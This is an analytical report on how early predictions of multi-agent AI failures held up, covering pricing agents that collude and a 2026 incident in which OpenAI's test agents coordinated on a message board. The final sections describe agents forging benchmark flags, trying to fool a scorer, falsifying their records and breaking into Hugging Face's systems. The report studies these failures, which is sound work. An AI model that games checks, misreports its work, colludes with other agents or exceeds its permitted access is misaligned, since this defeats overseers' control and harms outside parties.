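# How well predictions from 2015 to 2020 about multi-agent AI failures held up once language-model agents arrived

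## What was predicted, and how to score it

A multi-agent failure is a bad outcome that arises from the interaction of two or more AI systems rather than from any one of them alone. The standard example, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, predates modern AI. Trading programs belonging to competing firms reacted to one another's orders, and US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. Between 2015 and 2020, a few researchers tried to predict what such failures would look like once machine-learning systems were common and acted on the world with little supervision.

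Hardly any such systems existed then, but they do now. An LLM agent is a large language model that has a task, some tools and a record of its work so far, and that acts step by step with little human input. Companies run these agents in large numbers, often in teams, and researchers have tested groups of them in many experiments, which makes it possible to check the old predictions.

They come from a handful of papers and reports, one blog post, and some experiments of the same years:

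- Leibo and colleagues, and separately Lowe and colleagues, ran experiments in 2017 in which several programs learned side by side by reinforcement learning: training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely.
- Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the ways in which a measure comes apart from the thing it is supposed to measure.
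- Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI would arrive as a collection of services and not as one mind, and that collusion among such systems would be easy to prevent.
- Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a society that slowly loses control by optimising whatever it can measure, and a sudden version in which automated systems fail in a cascade.
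- Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, listed five ways in which agents can ruin one another's results.
- Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation (2019–2020) asked how powerful AI systems might end up in destructive conflict, extortion and social dilemmas, where each party's selfish choice leaves everyone worse off.
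- Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that making one AI serve one person well would not be enough.
- Calvano and colleagues (2020), who are economists, studied what learning programs do when they set prices against each other.
- Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a research field devoted to cooperation, and listed collusion and coercion among its possible downsides.

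Not all of these are forecasts. Critch and Krueger wrote that they offered a value judgement "in place of a prediction", and that their scenarios showed what might happen and should be avoided. Clifton's agenda is largely a list of questions. Dafoe and colleagues wrote mostly about abilities they hoped someone would build. Manheim and Drexler made more definite predictions than the others, so theirs are easier to prove wrong.

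### The agents they had in mind

The typical agent in this literature is a learner or planner that maximises a fixed reward. In Manheim's toy models, each agent has a metric, which it measures and optimises, and a goal, which its designer wanted the metric to represent. The agents optimise separately, without explicit coordination or advance knowledge of each other. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that their own picture came from deep learning and reinforcement learning, which they were "especially impressed by and immersed in", and they wanted training environments in which cooperation could be learned and measured.

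Drexler disagreed, writing that studies of superintelligence had borrowed the "rational utility-directed agent" from an idealised model of human decision makers, and that real AI systems need not resemble it. He also argued in one chapter that producing a system by reinforcement learning does not by itself make it seek reward. But his report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, and four years later he acknowledged that language models had moved far from anything he had anticipated.

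An LLM agent starts from a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. Developers then train the network to follow instructions well, using worked examples, human ratings and, increasingly, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. To turn this model into an agent, a program gives it instructions, a description of its tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a next step, such as a command to run or a message to send. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating until the task is finished or the budget runs out. In a team, one agent (the orchestrator) splits up the job and writes instructions for the others (its subagents).

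This matters for the old predictions in three ways. A deployed LLM agent usually has no single number to maximise. Its goals depend on its written instructions and on habits from training, so a theory about over-optimised numbers applies most directly to the training, or to tasks that come with a score. The agent also starts out knowing many human conventions. A learning program of 2017 had to discover by trial and error that restraint helps when a resource is shared, whereas an LLM has already been trained on many accounts of overfishing. Finally, LLM agents can talk to each other in plain language, unlike the agents in Manheim's toy models.

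In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a later survey of the field, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of instances of it. Many agents that interact will therefore share a base model, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that this may make it easier for them to reason about one another. That should help them coordinate, including where nobody wants them to. Sharing a base model also makes them likely to make the same mistakes.

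### Goodhart's law and its variants

Many of the specific predictions rest on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a metric to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, arguing that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control.

Goodhart wrote of "any observed statistical regularity", in the singular, and people applied his idea to AI much later. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that people had been grouping together as Goodhart's law.

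If a school wants its pupils to learn and judges them by an exam, learning is the goal and the exam score is the metric.

The score is partly learning and partly luck, so a school that selects its top scorers also selects for luck. This is the regressional variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as M = G + noise. If learning and luck vary equally and independently, each along a bell curve, then a pupil who scores four points above the average is, in expectation, only two points above it in learning. Some gap remains unless the exam measures learning perfectly.

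The extremal variant concerns unusual cases. Among ordinary pupils, those who revise more both learn more and score higher. That relationship may no longer hold for a pupil who does nothing but sit past papers for a year. Either the school's rule was a simplification that worked well enough for ordinary pupils, or the relationship really does change past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed for.

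In the causal variant, the school itself breaks the link between scores and learning by changing scores in a way that bypasses learning. The most obvious case is a teacher who changes the marks. A less obvious case from the same paper is a planner who picks a site for its wind speed and then builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals causes the damage. If the school pays teachers by their pupils' scores, some teachers will change the marks for their own benefit. The act is the same as before, but now the school has an opponent who knows which metric it uses and plans how to exploit it.

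Only this last variant needs a second party. Manheim and Garrabrant treated it briefly and noted that there were "clearly further dynamics worth exploring", which Manheim explored in the 2019 paper. He started from the idea that other agents' actions can cause any of the four mechanisms to affect an agent, which may be called a multiparty Goodhart effect. Every agent works from a simplified model of a world that includes other agents, and those agents use simplified models too. Designers are often tempted to treat these other agents as noise.

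Manheim used poker to show how quickly this becomes unmanageable. Four-player Texas Hold'em with no betting has about 4 × 10^18 possible combinations of cards. Even a two-player game has a size of about 10^18 when restricted betting is allowed. These counts understate the difficulty, because each player must also work out what the other's bets reveal and which are bluffs.

### Five ways for agents to fail together

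Manheim's five failure modes are these:

- Accidental steering: agents together push a system into a state none of them planned for, so that their metrics fail.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash or waste effort because they do not plan together.
- Adversarial misalignment: one agent exploits the gaps in another agent's model of the world.
- Input spoofing and filtering: one agent feeds another false evidence, or hides true evidence from it.
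- Goal co-option: one agent takes control of what another pursues, by changing its objective or the system it runs on.

He called the list "conceptually complete" but limited its scope. Most of his examples involve two parties, such as an attacker and a victim, or several agents that are each harmless alone. He left out cases where agents manipulate others indirectly or work together to manipulate a system, and acknowledged that larger groups might fail in different ways. He also excluded basic design failures, such as a system picking up a bias from its training data, and only briefly discussed feedback loops in which a system's outputs are used as evidence of its accuracy.

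Manheim's definition leaves another gap because it excludes collusion, in which agents that were meant to compete or work separately act together against the rules or interests of the people who set them up. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent's behaviour harms *its own* outcome because of what others do. Colluding agents may do very well by their own metrics while harming somebody outside the group. Manheim mentions collusion only in passing, to observe that his failure modes can stop it from being profitable. Any credit for predicting it belongs mainly to other people on the list.

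### One AI or many

Most safety writing of the period was about a single AI system. Critch and Krueger called the usual setting single/single delegation, in which one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system, and judged that technical work on catastrophic risk had "focussed primarily" on it. Manheim had made the same complaint a year earlier. Neither critique seems to have changed much, as Hammond and colleagues still found multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied" in 2025. They explained that multi-agent systems were still rare and that even a single agent posed plenty of unsolved problems. Those are fair reasons to work on the simpler problem first, but they aren't evidence that its solution will carry over to multi-agent systems.

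Critch and Krueger argued that a method for making one powerful AI system do what one person wants would not be enough once there were many systems and many owners. They expected the first such system to lead to that situation soon. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis. Each system may still do what its owner wants, but the owners want different things, and the original method doesn't address how their systems interact.

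The thesis has held, since developers sell many customers access to the same model, and rivals imitate it. It was also a safe prediction, because software is easy to copy. Its consequences are contested. Critch and Krueger wrote that an optimist could expect people to manage the many systems through ordinary politics, and could cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. A pessimist, they wrote, could cite the flash crash, or the First World War, in which military technology changed faster than generals could adapt. They did not choose between these views and asked only that researchers prepare.

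People who worked on multi-agent problems did not always rank them first. Manheim accepted as valid Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's arguments that a singleton, a single AI that dominates all others, was the more important source of existential risk. He argued that multi-agent failures still deserved attention because they were already happening, for example in financial markets, and would get worse.

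The question came up again in 2026, after large numbers of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked another company. One critic accused the safety field of a "monolith fixation", saying that OpenAI had not monitored for known multi-agent risks and that commentators then discussed the attack as though the danger were one rogue model. The charge of neglect fits what Critch and Krueger had reported in 2020. The critic's other claim, that the threat was known in advance, is weaker when applied to 2015 to 2020. Nearly all the literature cited for it dates from 2023 or later, and in the one cited work from 2015 to 2020, Drexler argued that collusion was easy to avoid.

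### The scoring rule

None of these authors attached probabilities to their multi-agent predictions, and they gave few dates. Manheim thought it "unquestionable" that the failures would continue but unclear how quickly they would appear. Critch and Krueger's "soon after" is about as close as anyone came to a deadline. The usual tools for grading forecasts need a probability and a resolution date, so they are no use here. The rule below is this report's own. It puts four questions to each prediction:

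1. Did the failure occur, in an experiment or in the world?
2. Did it occur by the mechanism the author described?
3. Did it occur under the conditions the author described?
4. Could the prediction have turned out false?

The answers lead to one of five verdicts. A prediction *held* if the failure occurred by the stated mechanism and under conditions reasonably close to the stated ones. It *held by another mechanism* if the predicted failure occurred but the explanation was wrong. It *failed* if the conditions were in place and people looked for the failure, but it did not appear or the opposite happened. It is *not yet tested* if the conditions have not arisen or nobody has looked properly. The last verdict, *not foreseen*, is for failures that occurred but were not described in any of the listed works.

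Whether a prediction identified the right mechanism is a separate question because the remedy depends on it. A prediction that was right about a clash between agents but wrong about its cause would have led engineers to build the wrong fix. For example, a shared message channel should help if two agents clash because neither can tell the other its plans, but if their instructions conflict, they may use the channel to argue.

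The fourth question affects how much the verdict is worth, though not the verdict itself. Manheim argued that the preconditions for his failures are necessarily present wherever complex agents interact without coordination, because every model simplifies. If that is right, finding some example of each failure was close to guaranteed, and several of his examples had already happened, including Enron's manipulation of electricity prices in California. Evidence could more easily count against his prediction that more sophisticated agents would be more likely to trigger these failures. It could also count against Hammond and colleagues, who expect clashes between agents that share a goal to tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, while conflict and collusion may get worse.

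A warning can prevent the failure it predicts. Critch and Krueger wrote that the most useful pessimism makes its own predictions false in this way. If someone prevented a failure because of a warning, the verdict is *not yet tested*, and anyone defending the prediction has to show that the prevention was real.

### The danger of hindsight

It is easy to be generous to an old text once the outcome is known. In 2026, prompted by the OpenAI attack, Luke Muehlhauser, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked the AI model Claude to grade four documents written before 2015: an essay by Yudkowsky, a paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives AI systems would tend to have, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a 2013 conversation. He asked how prescient each was and which of its claims were most clearly wrong, then had the model criticise and correct its own findings. By his summary, Yudkowsky's essay and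 Bostrom's book were mostly right about the problem and mostly wrong about the technology.

That may well be right. Muehlhauser asked for the errors and said he had not vetted the results. But a dramatic event resembling what the documents warned of had prompted the exercise. Claude, the grader, had information about the outcomes and no fixed standard for how close a match had to be. The grading was not independent either, because Muehlhauser took part in the 2013 conversation, as did Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude. The unvetted grade is a reason to read the documents, but not much more.

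The predictions of 2015 to 2020 are also easy to match to events after the fact. "Agents will exploit one another" fits almost any harmful incident online. A useful check is to ask how likely a sensible person who had never read the theory would have thought the failure was. If the theory made the failure inevitable and that person would have given it a 90 percent chance, seeing it raises the odds in favour of the theory by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11 percent, whereas the odds would rise tenfold if the person would have given it a 10 percent chance.

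## Pricing agents that keep prices high together

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91 (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

Eisen watched the two sellers for a week and worked out their rules, which Adweek later quoted. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Starting from profnath's $1.73 million, bordeebook would charge $2.20 million, and ten more rounds would take its price to $23.7 million. The price peaked there on 18 April, when profnath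 noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

Both prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above one, and shrink towards zero if it is below one. If the product is 1.268 and is applied once a day, the price of a $35.54 book passes $2 million in under seven weeks.

Manheim cites the episode as an example of accidental steering, because each seller's pricing rule was harmless alone and neither seller planned the result. It was not collusion, because firms collude to make money and a book priced at $23 million earns its seller nothing.

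### Programs that learned to punish a price cut

The main prediction about collusion came from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020, first circulated in 2018), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs compete by setting prices. They concluded that collusion without communication was "more than a remote theoretical possibility".

Their basic market has two firms with similar products. In every period both firms set a price at the same moment, and customers divide between them by a standard formula:

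share of firm 1 = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms set prices only once, both would charge about 1.47. This is the competitive price, at which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

The formula also shows why high prices are hard to keep. When both firms charge 1.92, each earns 0.34 per potential customer. If one cuts its price to 1.65, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.20, less than the 0.22 each would earn under competition.

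To compare markets, Calvano and colleagues used a profit-gain index:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 percent when the firms compete fully and 100 percent when they do as well as a monopolist.

The programs used Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table with an entry for every combination of last period's two prices and the price it might charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimated the current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program moved the entry for the price it had just charged slightly towards the profit it had made plus 0.95 times the highest estimate for the new situation. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest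 estimate.

Learning this way is slow. Calvano and colleagues counted a session as settled once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 consecutive periods. With mid-range settings, the programs took 850,000 periods on average, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Once they had settled, the profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent across the whole range of settings.

The programs might have charged high prices only because they had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Both programs then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut typically reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent, and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent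 of cases. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut, made only modest gains, as did programs that gave little weight to future profit.

Economists still argue about this mechanism. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, lists later papers that attribute apparently collusive prices to too little exploration or to the learning rule itself. Lee also cites evidence that German petrol stations in local markets with two firms raised their margins after both firms had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That fits the prediction, although firms rarely disclose what their software does.

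The more practical objection was that the software learned too slowly, since no firm would wait centuries for it. The economist Timo Klein wrote in 2020 that advances in AI might remove this obstacle sooner than people expected, and they did.

### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first test with LLM agents, using Calvano and colleagues' market. Two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. In each period, each agent received its cost, the notes it had written to itself in the previous period, and up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions put long-run profit first and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. Nobody told either agent the demand formula or that its competitor was also a program. The agents could communicate only through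 their prices.

Fish and colleagues tried two wordings of the agents' instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profit. The other pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first wording, while the second gave a profit gain of about 55 percent. The second wording gave the agents no new information, because agents with the first wording also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more. A firm could therefore move its prices much closer to the monopoly level with a sentence that looks innocent.

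In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues repeat the test on GPT-5.2 with the first wording. The agents averaged a profit of 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Their profit gain was (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29), or 43 percent. After two years of better models, the agents still earned more than they would have under competition, though their profit gain was well below GPT-4's. The agents' memory also worked differently, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the drop.

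In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each agent aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by round 3. One had already written in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niche. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. LLM agents have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses.

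Matching prices through the private channel is collusion in the ordinary sense. The silent games are harder to interpret because firms with identical costs also charge identical prices when they compete. Even an exact match is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the price is well above the competitive level. Anthropic calls the silent games collusion too, and may be right, but it gives no price levels or profits for them. Fish and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that LLM agents can collude without talking.

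### Why the agents don't undercut each other

Calvano and colleagues' programs kept their prices up because they had learned, over hundreds of thousands of periods, that rivals punish price cuts. LLM agents may do something similar, since Fish and colleagues found that an agent tended to follow its competitor's price. With the first prompt wording, a competitor's cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and the effect faded over several periods.

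They interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments. If so, the punishment is very mild. According to the demand formula, a firm that started at the monopoly price and then undercut such a competitor would gain more than twice as much from the cut as it lost afterwards.

Lee's experiment also shows little punishment. Lee put four sellers in a market for 200 periods and ran them on the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. After the first 30 periods, Claude agents that a competitor had just undercut lowered their own price in the next period only 18 percent of the time, and Gemini agents did so 22 percent of the time. But many of these undercuts must have been only a cent or two, so there was often little to punish. A fairer test would force one agent to cut its price sharply, as Calvano and colleagues did.

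The timing is stronger evidence against learned punishment. Lee's all-Claude markets settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, and Anthropic's agent warned about price wars in round 1, before it had any experience of the game.

The agents probably learned to avoid price wars from their training data. Textbooks, business advice and antitrust cases all discuss price wars, and LLMs have trained on a great deal of such text. To test whether the idea affects prices, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, wiped its other notes, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopoly mark-up of 0.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents' notes therefore do influence their prices, though each sentence has only a small effect.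 Fish and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet trace the aversion to price wars to particular training documents.

Training on human text can't fully explain why agents keep prices high, because Lee's four models were all trained on plenty of it and behaved very differently. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for DeepSeek and minus 15 percent for GPT. The DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in more than half of their notes, far more than the others, yet half of their markets ended near the competitive price after a run of one-cent undercuts. Such notes may refer to a price war the agent is trying to avoid or to one already under way.

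Copies of one model may simply make similar choices. Lee's opening prices support this, since Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases and Claude agents opened at 2.50 in all 220. The monopoly price with four sellers is 2.05. Copies of either model therefore start at the same price, above the monopoly level, and end up colluding if they stop cutting prices soon enough.

Sellers that run on different models can also keep prices high together. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents had a profit gain of 92 percent, higher than markets with only Gemini or only Claude agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) used a different market, in which two firms choose how much of two products to sell. According to Lee, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much there as pairs of the same model.

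LLM agents probably collude because they start with high prices, predict that continued cuts would start a price war, and keep prices unchanged once they are stable. Sharing model weights makes it easier for them to start high. Punishing rivals that cut prices may also help a little, but these agents did not need to discover that tactic by trial and error.

### What happens when the sellers differ

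Competing firms rarely run the same software with the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much such differences affect collusion, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They measured price lift, the percentage by which prices exceed the competitive level. The table lists their results alongside those for Q-learning programs and for Lee's four-seller markets. Price lift and profit gain are different measures, so only figures within a row are comparable.

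| Change to the market | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Q-learning sellers instead of two | profit gain | 85% | 56% | Calvano and colleagues |
| One Q-learning seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | profit gain | 85% | 71% | Calvano and colleagues |
| One of two LLM agents cares only about immediate profit | price lift | 22% | 10% | Keppo and colleagues |
| One of two LLM agents sees less market data | price lift | 22% | 7% | Keppo and colleagues |
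| A Q-learning program replaces one LLM agent | price lift | 22% | 2–8% | Keppo and colleagues |
| Five LLM agents instead of two | price lift | 22% | 3% | Keppo and colleagues |
| A smaller model replaces one of two LLM agents | price lift | 22% | 21% | Keppo and colleagues |
| Four different LLMs instead of four copies of one | profit gain | 40% | 2% | Lee |

Most of these differences weaken collusion, some of them drastically, but there are exceptions. Keppo and colleagues found a price lift of 36 percent with three agents, more than with two. The smaller model did not disrupt collusion, because it followed the price the larger one set.

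Instructions about patience had mixed effects too. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to care only about immediate profit, prices fell to the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. An instruction to prefer earlier profit may be too weak to affect prices.

Unequal costs can even help pricing agents avoid competing. In the experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, two LLM firms could each make one of two products more cheaply than the other firm. Without communicating, they divided the market, each withdrawing from the product that the other made more cheaply.

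Among Lee's mixed markets, the one with an agent from each company had almost no profit gain, which appears best for customers, but variety may not be the reason. Only 11 of the 100 markets that included GPT agents ever settled on a stable price, compared with 102 of the 120 without them, because one erratic model was enough to keep the others changing their prices. Lee's estimates of the effect of mixing are also rough, since each mixture had only 20 runs.

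Multi-agent failures can also make collusion unprofitable, as Manheim noted in contrast to Dixon's earlier work on how collusion evolves. In 4 of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, for example, prices froze at 3.00, the agents' opening price. So many customers chose not to buy that each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

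GPT agents overshot more often. In 14 of their 20 markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2. Each agent's rule was to keep its price near its competitors' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. The two Amazon booksellers did much the same, but in these markets nobody stepped in.

Even when collusion succeeds, firms that keep prices high can lose profit to firms that slightly undercut them. In markets that Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79. This six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the available collusive profit from the Gemini firms to the DeepSeek firms.

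### Verdict

Calvano and colleagues' prediction held, but by another mechanism. In the same market, LLM agents keep prices above the competitive level without being told to and without communicating. They do it within tens of periods instead of hundreds of thousands, and mostly without the learned punishments that made the original result so convincing.

The prediction could easily have failed, because in early laboratory experiments with people, silent collusion was rare among three sellers and almost unknown among four. Later experiments were less clear-cut, but in 2018 a sensible person would probably have given low odds that four copies of a language model would collude silently in about a dozen periods. Evidence from real markets is still missing. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic already use generative AI in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues judge such uses too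 recent to have produced public data at scale.

Manheim was right that failures can spoil collusion, and the overpriced markets failed through the mechanism he described, accidental steering. His prediction deserves less credit, though, because he claimed only that this can happen, and most of the all-Claude and all-Gemini markets colluded at a good profit.

The change of mechanism matters for regulators. A regulator who tests pricing software by cutting a price and looking for retaliation would catch Calvano and colleagues' programs, but might well find nothing wrong in a settled market of Claude agents. Another approach is to tell the agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI*, a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside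 enforcement did.

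## Test agents that organised themselves to cheat

Collusion between pricing agents usually weakened as more sellers joined. Drexler had made a similar claim about AI systems in general and based a safety proposal on it. A very capable AI may deceive the people who ask it for help, and they may be unable to tell. Drexler proposed asking several systems the same question and having others look for faults in what they propose. The usual objection was that the systems would cover for one another. In one chapter of his 2019 report, he argued that such collusion "can readily be avoided".

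The chapter is about "oracles", systems that only answer questions. Drexler assumed that builders could control what information reached the oracles, but he treated each oracle as an actor that might have reasons to join in a deception.

### Six conditions

Drexler argued that collusion gets harder when there are more parties and when they differ more in knowledge, ability and role. In 2019 he listed five conditions that favour collusion and their five opposites, which disrupt it. By 2022 he had added a sixth pair, on communication, which also appears in his later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He predicted that builders would naturally choose the conditions that disrupt collusion, because those conditions make for better systems anyway.

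| Favours collusion | Disrupts collusion | Why builders would choose the disruptive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Several competing systems give better answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similar actors, with shared histories and aims | Diverse actors, some with opposed aims | Proposers and critics have different aims by design |
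| Free communication | Communication through a few limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions with observable moves | Single decisions, mostly unobserved | A fixed model with no memory treats each problem afresh |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Little shared knowledge of the situation | Each system gets only the information its task needs |

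The conditions depend on each other. Suppose 20 critics check a deceptive answer, and each has a 10 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the deception's chance of surviving is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If they are copies that all make the same decision, its chance of surviving is 90 percent, the same as with one critic. And if exposure by a single critic changes nothing, adding more critics may not help.

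Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the standard objection in a 2022 discussion of the proposal. He wrote that there is "a certain hubris" in expecting to make 20 entities much smarter than people defect when they can all do better by cooperating. Each could work out how the others were likely to decide, and cooperate with those that would cooperate in return. Drexler replied that this was no reason to dismiss the approach, since he claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion.

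Yudkowsky did not think weaker systems were the hard case. He could believe that people might keep them from cooperating, but doubted that they would be useful enough to matter. Another participant raised the problem that copies of a system may have no reason to defect from one another. Drexler agreed that copies needed care, and that for some purposes builders must treat several copies as a single source of information.

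### What the agents did in July 2026

Four years later, a large group of agents well short of superintelligence colluded, though nobody had set them up to cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

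The agents began leaving each other messages during training. In May, an OpenAI agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note asking for it in an internal service that supplied software packages to all the agents. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In early July heavy agent traffic brought the service down, and OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. One internal team had noticed the message board in May, but according to OpenAI the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about it or see why it mattered.

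OpenAI then restarted its evaluations, including ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag, which proves that the agent succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in its own closed environment, and gave some of them enough budget to work for days.

The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents looked for help mainly with those 198 tasks. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

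Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas in the package service. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

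Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They did not submit the flags right away because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read a transcript of each agent's work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so any agent could have scored full marks immediately, but hundreds of them spent the next few days trying to fool the check they expected.

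About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget arrived. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent decided to delegate and became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed part of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work traceable to this organiser.

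The organiser's projects were all meant to make a cheat look legitimate. Some agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others studied the scorer. Agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small tests that worked.

Nobody had given the agents rules for working together at this scale, so they made up their own. Each shared file or project had an owner, and other agents could post a hold or a veto. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. Other agents followed the rules less faithfully. One invited vetoes on a risky step, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically.

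The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of the work on the scorer. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the company's production systems, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs in its private files, and copied private data and code. After one agent showed that a break-in was possible, hundreds dropped other projects to join. New coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes" of the attack, while the earlier organiser played a smaller part.

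About 700 of the 1,200 agents that had used the board (58 percent) took part. Wijk and colleagues also report that over 90 percent joined, but that figure covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Together, the two figures imply that at most about a third of the other agents joined. Many of those had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after its peak.

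Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week later.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of the group's questions could be answered only by an agent that was willing to fail. Testing how the scorer worked, for example, required an agent to submit its work, after which it stopped running and could not learn from the result. Several agents therefore arranged for a report to reach the board after they stopped running. This risked disrupting the scoring of their own task, and only other agents benefited.

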